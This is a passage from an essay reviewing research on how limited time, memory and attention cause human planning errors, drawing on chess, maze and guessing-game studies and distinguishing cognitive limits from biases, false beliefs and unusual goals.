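People generally reported noticing the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. Across the 84 obstacles, the effect size was 0.52, which psychologists conventionally call large. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. They hid the obstacles once people started moving, and later asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and their confidence.

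People might remember an obstacle only because they had looked at it or passed it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of breadcrumbs along somebody else's route. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after controlling for what these two groups remembered. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and side effects of ordinary search. On each of nine measures of attention or memory, removing the model's predictions worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor, or more than removing all but one.

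Sensible simplifications can still lead to accidents. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the living room, leaves the couch out of the plan, and backs into the couch. The accident isn't evidence that the person wanted to hit it.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find the best map, however. They found it themselves by solving each maze with all 128 possible sets of obstacles, which takes far more work than solving the full maze once. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build the map as they imagine what will happen, rather than choosing it in advance. On this account, people look where the imagined action is heading and add an object only when it seems likely to matter. A model that works this way makes useful predictions while representing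 only a few objects. Their proposal also avoids part of the regress about deciding how to decide, because people never have to compare maps.

People also seem to divide up problems in ways that save effort. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) reports a large experiment in which a model that chooses subgoals to reduce planning effort predicted people's subgoals well. This fits Russell's point that people organise what they do into layers.

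### Seeing further and overlooking less

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues measured how many moves ahead people look. Chess is too complicated for reliable estimates, so they used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The game has about 10^16 positions, so nobody can search it completely.

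The model by van Opheusden and colleagues scores a position by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising continuations and drops the poor ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, to represent lapses of attention. Once fitted to the games of 40 people, it correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves held back for testing, far more than guessing among the empty squares would.

Thirty other people played five sessions against computer opponents and improved by about 90 Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a player rated 90 points above an opponent should score about 63 per cent against them. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' judgement of positions didn't improve. Among 1,000 people who played on a phone app, planning depth and attention also improved with practice,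 and so did judgement, which had started out worse.

In the five-session experiment, overlooking something on the board mattered at least as much as failing to look far enough ahead. Players' estimated planning depth was about four to six moves, but this depends on the model's assumptions about when people stop searching. The increase in depth with practice is more reliable than the estimate of depth.

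Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. With more time they planned more deeply, but they didn't play any better. From the shortest limit to the longest, their strength fell by an estimated 30 Elo points, with a standard error of about 24, so a large improvement is unlikely. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

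### Blunders in solved positions

Computers have used backward induction to find the result of perfect play in chess positions with only a few pieces, and stored the results in a *tablebase*. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase for up to six pieces to find out when players blunder. A blunder here is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments.

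The best predictor was the proportion of legal moves that were blunders. If this proportion is x, the blunder rate is roughly

x / (c − (c − 1)x)

where c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6 per cent for amateurs and 1 per cent for top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, it gives 38 and 8 per cent.

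Features of a chess position predicted blunders far better than the player's skill did. Anderson and colleagues took a sample of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and tried to predict which were which. Their predictions were 75 per cent accurate using features of the position, 55 per cent using the players' ratings, and 53 per cent using the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position's features did not improve accuracy. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where nine in ten possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where three in ten were.

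This is a useful warning against explaining a mistake by pointing to the person who made it, but it is weaker evidence for limited computation than it looks, because a player who moved at random would also blunder more when more of the moves were blunders. The formula describes a noisy player and doesn't limit how far ahead the player can see.

Better evidence comes from positions with the same number of moves and blunders, where Anderson and colleagues could still predict errors with about 70 per cent accuracy from the opponent's available replies. When only one move was sound, players blundered more if the blunder was hard for the opponent to punish. Limited search should produce this pattern, because such a blunder is also hard to see in advance. But when only one move was a blunder, the effect was the opposite, and Anderson and colleagues have no explanation.

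In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players may have learned a rule that usually works but fails in those positions, though this is a guess. In the positions that Anderson and colleagues present, the player had a forced win and couldn't gain anything by giving it up, so the blunders can't have been part of a deeper plan.

The amateurs had three minutes each for the whole game. Time mattered mainly once they had less than about ten seconds left, when their blunder rate rose steeply. Players also blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, even in the same position. People tend to think longer when they don't know what to do, so this doesn't mean that thinking made them worse.

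### Spending time where it helps

Chess players have to decide how long to think about each move, and thinking longer leaves them measurably less time for the rest of the game. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues studied this decision in 12.5 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). For each position, they compared the move that the chess program Stockfish ranks first after looking one move ahead with the move it ranks first after searching 15 levels deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves.

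At every time limit, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking was worth 0.4 of a win than when it was worth nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

Players can't know this benefit in advance, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much a player could expect to gain from thinking, given the uncertainty about each move's value. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when the obvious move turned out to be the best one, which was reasonable given what they knew beforehand.

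Russek and colleagues also used the games to measure what players lose by thinking longer, based on how much their chances fall as the clock runs down. Under both the best policy given that loss and the players' actual behaviour, thinking time rises with the benefit of thinking, but more and more slowly. The details don't match closely, though. The best policy is to move faster as time runs out, whereas people were slowest in the middle of the game. People also played at different speeds under different time limits, even when the time left, the position and the benefit were the same, perhaps because they had learned a typical pace for each kind of game.

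A simpler explanation for the main result may be that players just think until one move stands out, which takes longer in difficult positions, without any sense of what the thinking is worth. Russek and colleagues don't claim that players calculate the benefit. The argument about human error doesn't depend on such a calculation, because a crude habit that puts time roughly where it is useful still uses time tolerably well.

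### Professionals and an engine of equal strength

Most studies of chess errors compare people with a far stronger program. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, also compared them with a program that they had restricted to about human strength. They took more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games and had the restricted program choose a move in each position. A much stronger program then graded both choices. If professionals were limited in the same way as the restricted program, the differences between their choices and the program's should have no pattern.

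Professionals departed from the program's choice more often when they were short of time, when the position was complex, and when they moved quickly. They played worse than the program when short of time, but not systematically worse in complex positions, and their quick moves tended to be better than the program's. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that experience lets professionals recognise a good move without much calculation, although players may also move quickly because the right move is easy for a person to see.

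Professionals' departures also hurt them when they were ahead and helped them when they were behind. Limited search is a poor explanation for this difference, because a good position isn't obviously harder to calculate than a bad one. Players who are ahead may relax. They may also choose a simple, safe continuation that a strong program rates lower, which would be sensible for someone who might go wrong in a complicated one.

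A chess program's grades can therefore be unfair to human players. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) adds up the expected points that players lose per game by departing from a program's best moves. Kasparov lost an average of 0.52 points per game in 197 world championship games, where a win is worth one point. In a wider set of elite games, Bobby Fischer lost more (0.75) than Magnus Carlsen (0.66), but they scored equally on a measure that also counts results. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves led his opponents into more errors, so some of what the program counts as a loss may have been good play against a human.

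### When people can't see everything

Everyone in these games and experiments could see the whole problem or pay to uncover it. Planning with hidden information is harder to study, but there is some evidence from small partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In 2013 Shunan Zhang and Angela Yu compared several models of how people choose between slot machines in a simple bandit problem. The model that best fit people's choices differed from the optimal one in two ways. Its simulated players gradually discounted old results, as if the payout rates might have changed, although they were fixed. They also chose each pull as if it were the last one that could teach them anything.

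Both shortcuts save a lot of computation, and the model came closer to optimal winnings than the other simple models in the study. This is good evidence that people use limited resources tolerably well. But people might discount old results either because they forget them or because they wrongly believe that the machines change, and both could lead to the same choices.

In 2011, Finale Doshi-Velez and Zoubin Ghahramani reported a comparison of people and learning algorithms on two standard problems with incomplete observations. People learned much faster when the observations meant something to them, and often did far worse than the algorithms when they didn't. The participants had to discover how each problem worked as well as plan, so some of their errors were probably failures of learning.

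### Errors on problems that computers find easy

People blunder in chess endings that a computer plays perfectly, and they miss the best of 256 short sequences. These errors could support the second step of the argument, because they suggest that human limits are very tight. They could also be an objection, because the problems are too small for their size to explain the errors.

These problems are small only for a computer, which weakens the objection. A seven-piece chess tablebase takes up more than a hundred terabytes, and no player can memorise that. If people do better when they have less to work out or remember, a limit on computation or memory probably helps cause their errors.

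People often plan like resource-limited agents. Volunteers who missed a gain that lay behind a loss in a five-move problem found it in a three-move one. People planned close to the optimum when a screen displayed the information they would otherwise have had to remember. They also did better on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) when the observations were meaningful, even though the underlying decision problem was no smaller. These results suggest that memory and attention limit planning at least as much as the number of moves people can search, so a model that assumes a short planning depth and perfect attention will misjudge many human errors.

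However, people don't always plan like resource-limited agents. The volunteers who chose to lose 20 had only one move to consider. In a few endings the stronger players did worse, and extra time didn't improve play in four-in-a-row. Tight computational limits could explain these errors only indirectly, for instance through habits that people acquired because those habits usually save effort.

The evidence strongly supports one part of the second step, that people plan with limited resources. It also supports the claim that they use those resources fairly well, at least in games and short tasks with clear rules and quick feedback. People usually look where the important information is, ignore what doesn't matter and think longer when it could change their choice. But they don't use their resources optimally, and a model that assumes they do will mispredict how they prune, when they stop and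 how they use extra time.

These studies mostly assumed the remaining part, that people are pursuing goals. The researchers either set the goal and paid people to pursue it, or studied players who had chosen to compete. Their results are a good guide to someone who wants to win at chess, but a much poorer one to Fred, who wants to smoke and also wants to stop, or to someone choosing a career without much practice or feedback.

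## Telling limits from biases, false beliefs and other goals

People have limited time, memory and computing power even when they choose well, so the presence of these limits doesn't show that they caused an error. Fred wants to stop smoking, for example, but his limits may not be why he smokes. One test is whether he would still smoke if he had more time, memory and computing power. Similarly, every driver has imperfect eyesight, so crash investigators ask whether the driver would have crashed with better eyes.

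### Five causes of a poor action

To explain a poor choice, it also helps to ask what would have had to be different for the person to choose well. Steinhardt and Evans, who study how machines could learn people's values from behaviour, give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may wrongly believe that the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. They may have read the evidence but failed to follow the statistics, or they may understand the statistics and still feel safer with a pill that a friend strongly recommends.

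The same action can come from a false belief, an unusual goal, a cognitive limit, or a bias with some other source. It can also be a *slip*, an action the person didn't intend, such as pressing the wrong key.

| Cause | What would have prevented the action | Likely effect of more time or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bound | More time, memory or computing power | The error shrinks |
| Bias with another source | Less temptation, or a different wording | Little change |
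| False belief | A missing fact | Little change, unless the person uses the time to check |
| Unusual goal | Nothing that the person would welcome | The person pursues the goal more effectively |
| Slip | A second attempt | Fewer slips, if haste caused them |

Real errors often have more than one of these causes. A visitor who forgets a restaurant's location usually ends up with a false belief about it. Kasparov couldn't work out the line himself, so he trusted the machine's calculation and resigned a drawn game. People can also be wrong about their own limits. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* proposes that people overlook the noise in their own thinking. Someone who doesn't know that their mental arithmetic is unreliable has no reason to check it, even with plenty of time.

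An observer who only wants to know the person's goal often doesn't need to separate these mixtures of causes. The observer needs to know whether the person would take the action back if they could, and they usually would for every cause in the table except an unusual goal. An observer who wants to predict the next error also needs to know which causes are involved, because a reminder helps someone who forgets but not someone who is tempted.

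### Hard cases

A pupil divides 618 by 6 and gets 13 instead of 103, leaving out the zero. If they lost track of the columns, the mistake should appear only sometimes, more often in longer problems and less often on squared paper. If they believe that you write nothing when the divisor doesn't go into a digit, they will leave out the zero every time, however long they have. If it was a slip, they will probably notice it as soon as they look again. It is hard to distinguish these explanations from one wrong answer, but ten answers might be enough.

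The newcomer who takes a roundabout route to a restaurant could have forgotten the way or could want a walk. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which a program that infers goals from typing might conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to keep resetting them. Giving the newcomer a map would show whether they wanted a walk, but not whether they had forgotten the way, because a map also helps someone who never knew it. A better test is to give the newcomer only what they once knew, such as their own notes from the first visit. If they then take a direct route, they had forgotten the way.

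Fred is harder to classify. Evans and colleagues model people like him with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as $55. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, they change their mind and take the $100. In the same way, Fred can sincerely plan to quit smoking next month and still smoke when the month comes.

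This doesn't look like a shortage of computing power, since another hour of thought would tell Fred nothing new. A resource-rational explanation might still work, though. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes procrastination as often resulting from judging actions by their immediate costs and benefits, which works well when these agree with the long-term ones. Perhaps people favour immediate rewards because doing so usually saves them from planning. But that would explain where Fred's tendency came from, not why he gives in to it when the planning is already done.

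Fred might also have an unusual goal: he may enjoy smoking and only say that he wants to stop. The best evidence against this is that he pays to restrict himself, for example by throwing away cigarettes he has bought. In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported an experiment in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About one in nine signed up, and the offer raised the proportion of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points. Someone who was content to smoke had no reason to sign up. Refusing is much weaker evidence of being content to smoke, since a smoker who wrongly expects to quit easily would also see no need for the account.

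An observer who mistakes this kind of bias for a goal can badly misjudge what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational agent in her position would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never led to that conclusion.

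People make similar allowances for one another. Evans and colleagues showed each of 120 people one of two paths. On one, somebody set out for a vegetarian café and ended up in a doughnut shop. On the other, the person reached the café by a longer route that avoided the shop. The participants knew that this person was well informed and had preferred the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the second. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour around a doughnut shop on the way to the café. A slim majority, about 54 per cent, inferred that the person really preferred the café, although counting choices alone would have favoured the doughnuts. The model gave a similar probability of 59 per cent.

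A player who throws a game for money has an unusual goal, and will try to make each bad move look like an honest mistake. Researchers can sometimes detect this by checking whether results change with the stakes. Sumo wrestlers who win eight of their fifteen bouts in a tournament rise in the rankings, so the eighth win is worth much more than the ninth. In 2002 Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt studied wrestlers who had seven wins before their last bout. Against opponents who already had eight, they won about 80 per cent of the time, although their records predicted slightly under half. They may have tried harder, but when the same pairs next met, these wrestlers won only about 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that some were losing deliberately to return a favour.

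A player who settles for a draw in a good position may have an ordinary goal that the observer has misjudged. Suppose a draw would secure the tournament and a loss would lose it. Playing on would bring a win 60 per cent of the time, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 20 per cent, so it is worth 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the draw. But it also gives the player a one-in-five chance of losing the title. An observer could distinguish this goal from short-sightedness by looking at what the player does in similar positions when only a win would secure the tournament.

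### Where the signs mislead

Errors caused by cognitive limits should shrink when people have more time, more practice, simpler problems or aids such as pen and paper, while actions that reflect a person's goals should persist. These signs are useful, but each can mislead.

Extra time doesn't help with every limit. The four-in-a-row players planned more deeply when they had longer, but played no better, possibly because they overlooked more. Time can also reduce errors that have nothing to do with calculation. For example, someone who sleeps on an impulsive purchase may no longer want it in the morning. A player who is trying to lose can use extra time to make the loss more convincing.

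Improvement with practice doesn't by itself show that a limit caused the earlier errors. Practice often does help people manage their limits. In three experiments, Lieder and Griffiths found that people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, those who began by thinking too much learned to think less, and people learned to choose strategies that suited the problem. But practice with feedback also corrects false beliefs about a task.

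Simplifying a problem may change what people notice as well as how much they have to compute. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that 8 of those 10 and 95 of the other 990 test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 8/(8 + 95), or about 8 per cent. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solved problems like this 46 per cent of the time when they saw such counts, and 16 per cent when they saw the same information as probabilities. Calculating with counts takes fewer steps, so this result is consistent with a computational limit.

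Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use Statistics* that rewording a problem changed people's estimates even when the calculation stayed the same. The answers also clustered around several values, whereas simple noise would have scattered them around one. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that people attend to the most noticeable features of a problem and use only the statistics that go with them. Attention is limited too, so this selective focus might still count as a cognitive limit, but more time for arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

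Raising the stakes is another possible test, because people should try harder when errors matter more. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and colleagues reported offering students in Kenya more than a month's income for good answers to standard problems in judgement. The students took about 40 per cent longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Their errors evidently didn't come only from saving effort. They may have reached a limit that effort can't overcome, or they may have been confident in a wrong method.

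Regret suggests that an action wasn't what the person wanted, but a player who lost a game on purpose will pretend to regret it, and people sometimes defend honest mistakes out of pride. Researchers have proved that behaviour alone can't in general distinguish goals from errors, so all these tests depend on some outside assumption about the person.

### Heuristics and biases

Psychologists and economists disagree about how many of the well-known biases come from limits. In the *heuristics and biases* programme, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, researchers compare people's answers with the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to give people the number 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a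 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. This is *anchoring*, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their estimate towards it, even if it is irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge by heuristics that are usually useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They studied the errors to discover the heuristics, much as vision scientists study illusions. Their account leaves open whether these heuristics are the best a limited mind could use.

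Some of the errors don't seem to involve difficult calculations. In a study that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If u is the value of a sum of money and winning nothing is worth zero, the majority's first choice implies

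u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

which contradicts the majority's other choice. This is the *certainty effect*. No taste for money, however odd, explains both choices if people maximise expected utility. A different goal could, since someone might especially want to avoid the disappointment of giving up a sure prize and winning nothing. For such a person, neither choice need be an error.

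### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer disputes the standard itself and judges a heuristic by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an approach known as *ecological rationality*. One of his examples is *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, you first check the most reliable clue, perhaps whether each city is a capital. If only one is, you choose it and ignore the other clues. Otherwise, you check the next most reliable clue.

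In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects from city populations to school drop-out rates. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71 per cent. Take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

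Regression did worse on new data because it had *overfitted*, or treated accidents in the first data as if they were real patterns. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Here *bias* is used in its statistical sense, the error that remains on average, and *variance* measures how much a prediction depends on which data the predictor happened to see. Suppose the average wait at a restaurant is 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15. A diner who always assumes 25 minutes has a bias of 5 minutes and no variance. A diner who relies on the average of four visits has no bias, but will typically be wrong about the average wait by 7.5 minutes, and would need nine visits to bring that typical error down to 5.

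The stubborn diner lacks data, not computing power. Averaging four numbers is easy, and a faster brain wouldn't supply more data. An ideal reasoner with accurate expectations about restaurants could combine them with the four visits and do at least as well as either diner, but people rarely have such expectations. So some behaviour that looks like a shortcut for a limited mind may be a good response to limited experience. The success of take-the-best on 20 data sets doesn't show how often people use it.

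### Anchoring as a good use of time

Resource rationality keeps the usual standard for a correct answer, but also takes into account the time and computation needed to reach it. Lieder and his colleagues applied it to anchoring. Suppose someone knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and has to estimate its boiling point at the top of Everest (about 70 °C). In the model, people can't get the best estimate directly from what they know, but they can judge which of two values is more plausible.

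1. The person starts from a number already in mind, here 100.
2. They consider a nearby value at random, such as 92.
3. They move to it if it seems more plausible. If it seems less plausible, they sometimes move anyway, but less often the worse it looks.
4. They repeat this until the next adjustment would cost more time than the expected improvement is worth.

With enough adjustments, the starting point stops mattering. In one simulation, its influence had disappeared after 250 adjustments, but the optimal number was far smaller.

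A simplified version shows why. Suppose each adjustment halves the remaining distance on average, and a person loses one point for every degree of error and two for every adjustment. Three adjustments reduce the error from 30 degrees to 15, then 7.5, then 3.75. A fourth would save less than two points, so the person stops at about 74. Someone who started from 40 would stop at about 66. Both have used their time as well as possible, but their answers differ by about 8 degrees because they started from different places.

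The model also predicts when anchoring should increase or decrease. If time pressure raises the penalty for each adjustment to five points, the person who started from 100 stops after two adjustments, at 77.5. If the penalty for errors doubles instead, they make four and stop at about 72. In two experiments, Lieder and his colleagues confirmed that anchoring increased with a higher penalty for time and decreased with a higher penalty for errors, whether people thought of the starting number themselves or an experimenter supplied it.

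These results are good evidence that saving time contributes to anchoring. They are harder to reconcile with the findings from 1974 and Kenya that rewards did not reduce it. Lieder argues that the model can explain why incentives work in some experiments and not others. One possibility is that people who don't know whether the anchor is too high or too low gain little from adjusting further. But saving time explains only why people stop adjusting early, not why they would start from a number on a wheel of fortune.

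Limits may affect even simple choices, such as those between gambles. Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan doubted this in their textbook because the descriptions of the gambles are so short, but short descriptions don't rule out a limit on precision. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) argue that a brain with a limited range of responses should devote most of it to the values it meets most often. Suppose a diner can distinguish only ten levels of price, and each level covers a tenth of the meals they come across. If half of those meals cost between $10 and $15, the diner will notice differences of about a dollar in that range. If a tenth cost between $40 and $90, the diner will treat $45 and $85 as much the same. The diner's judgements then depend on what they are used to, a pattern that economists have often treated as irrational.

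### Inventing a cost for every error

The most damaging objection to resource rationality is that a theorist can make any choice look optimal by assuming that the better option would have taken too much effort to consider. If a person takes $3 when they could have had $5, the theorist can propose that considering the $5 would have taken $2.50 worth of effort. An explanation that can be adjusted to fit every possible error doesn't explain why people make the particular errors they do.

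Some peer commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article objected that, with enough attempts, researchers can usually find computational costs that make behaviour in a laboratory task look almost rational. Lieder and Griffiths revise a model's assumptions when it fits badly, which makes this a real danger. The costs may be wrong even if the model fits well. To show that people really are rational, researchers would have to set the costs in advance.

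Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, adds that many models of the mind usually fit the same behaviour, and that the apparent biases are optimal only under particular assumptions about the resources computation uses. He also notes that a good reason for thinking in a certain way doesn't explain how people came to think that way. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. The argument about human error doesn't need such a standard.

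Other commentators pointed to errors that don't seem to save time, memory or effort. For example, people sometimes become more convinced of a belief after seeing evidence that should weaken it at least slightly. Someone short of time or memory might ignore the evidence, but moving in the wrong direction takes as much effort as moving in the right one. Distrust of the source could explain some of these cases, and later studies have rarely found that corrections backfire. The example still helps to tell limits from other causes of error, because a limit more naturally explains why someone adjusts too little than why they adjust in the wrong direction.

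Lieder and Griffiths replied that their method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. That is reasonable for a method, but anyone who blames a particular error on a limit needs evidence of that limit besides the error itself. Sometimes an experimenter can control how much people lose by taking longer. In some perception experiments, people judge which way a set of dots is moving, as many times as they like, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Spending longer on one judgment means giving up points they could have earned on others, so researchers can calculate how long people should look. Lieder and Griffiths report that people look for too long. This is evidence against the idea that people use their time optimally, but it also shows that the idea can be tested and found wrong.

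A theory can also predict behaviour that nobody has seen. Lieder and his colleagues had a computer search for the best way to choose between gambles when looking at each payoff costs money. When one outcome was much more likely than the others and the stakes were low, the search found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described. A person using it looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome, and takes the first that pays enough. With a top prize of 25 cents and a cost of 1 cent per look, "enough" was about 16 cents. A later experiment found that people used this heuristic very often in the settings where it was best. Overall, people's choices between gambles were at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been.

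Simple perceptual choices give less support to the idea that people are nearly optimal. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many tasks in which people fell short of the optimum. They recommended that researchers study how people decide instead of arguing about whether they are optimal. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (2020), Yeon and Rahnev ran four experiments in which people chose between several options. Most of the information their senses had picked up was lost before the decision. This looks like a severe limit on what information reaches the decision, rather than on how long people think.

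People may fall short of the optimum because they use the wrong method or because they use the right one imprecisely, and the shortfall alone doesn't show which. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that many earlier reports of suboptimal perception couldn't distinguish between these causes, and proposes comparing models that include either fault, both or neither.

Explaining errors in economic choices may well require both noise and bias. In *Noise and Bias* (2026), the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer develops a model in which people sometimes maximise value imprecisely and sometimes follow a simpler shortcut. The certainty effect shows why noise alone isn't enough, since noise can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. Suppose a softmax chooser takes the sure 3,000 over the gamble 80 per cent of the time. Dividing all the probabilities by four makes the difference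 in value a quarter as large, so the chooser should still pick the chance of 3,000 about 59 per cent of the time. Only 35 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's participants picked it.

A mixture can produce both results. Suppose that people follow the rule "take the sure thing" in about 78 per cent of choices that include one, and otherwise maximise imprecisely with a preference for the chance of 4,000. This predicts that 80 per cent will choose the 3,000 when it is certain and 35 per cent when it is not. A model with two adjustable numbers can easily match two percentages, so this fit is not evidence for the mixture. Alós-Ferrer's better evidence is two new experiments, one on probability judgements and one on the certainty effect, in which neither noise nor shortcuts alone could explain what people did. If the mixture is right, an observer who saw only the choices with a sure prize would conclude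 that most people dislike risk, even though the same people prefer the riskier option whenever they weigh up its value.

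## Limited reasoning about an opponent

In a game, unlike a gamble, the odds depend on the reasoning of another player, who also has limited time, memory and computing power. This changes what counts as an error. In chess, backward induction finds the best move against an opponent who never makes a mistake, but a different move may be better against anyone else.

Suppose a player can make a quiet move that leads to a draw, or set a trap that loses if the opponent finds the one good reply and wins otherwise. If the opponent finds the reply with probability q, the trap is worth 1 − q points on average, and the draw is worth half a point. The trap is the better choice when q is below one half, but an engine that assumes perfect replies will mark it as a blunder regardless of q. If Kasparov's pawn move in game 6 was a gamble, his mistake was to underestimate q.

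### Gambits

A *gambit* is a chess opening in which a player gives up material, usually a pawn, to bring other pieces into play faster. *Gambits* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) compares the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of several gambits with expert players' replies in a database of about two million games. The Stafford Gambit, in which Black lets White take a central pawn, has the worst evaluation of those listed. When the engine's scores are converted into probabilities, Black's chance of winning falls from 42 per cent before the gambit to 19 per cent afterwards if White replies perfectly.

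White often misses the best reply. In one position from this gambit, the experts found it only 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of them chose a bishop move that leaves Black with a 48 per cent chance. Weighting each reply by how often the experts played it gives Black a chance of about 44 per cent, slightly more than before the gambit. In another position, 59 per cent of the experts found the best reply, and the same calculation gives Black only 29 per cent.

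Maharaj and colleagues examined nine positions. On average, the gambit player's chance is about 52 per cent before the gambit, 38 per cent against the best reply and 49 per cent against the experts' actual replies. They picked positions where opponents are prone to go wrong, which makes gambits look stronger than they generally are. On the other hand, the 49 per cent figure allows for only one mistake and assumes perfect play afterwards.

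Maharaj and colleagues conclude that gambits are irrational and reflect a taste for bets with a small chance of a large gain. This seems too harsh, because it judges gambits by how they do against perfect replies. Against the experts in the database, gambits did only about 3 percentage points worse, and Maharaj and colleagues expect them to work better against weaker players. A club player who wants to win could reasonably play one.

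Provoking errors may matter even among the best players, as it perhaps did for Bobby Fischer. Ismail points out that top players all prepare with engines, so they know the moves that engines rate highest, and these often lead to draws.

### How far ahead others think

To exploit an opponent's limits, a player has to predict them. Economists study such predictions with a guessing game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an early experiment with this game.

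The average can't be above 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and so on down to 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

In a *level-k model*, people stop this reasoning after a few steps. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average guess is 50. A level-1 player believes everybody else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player believes everybody else is at level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 respond perfectly to what they expect, but they expect everyone else to think one step less than they do.

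Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which players expect a mixture of people who think less than they do. In this *cognitive hierarchy model*, the proportion of people who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them, but believe that nobody else thinks as far as they do. At τ = 1.5, about 22 per cent of people take no steps and 33 per cent take one. A two-step player therefore expects 40 per cent of the others to guess 50 on average and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. That makes an overall average of 40, so the player guesses 26.7.

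| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

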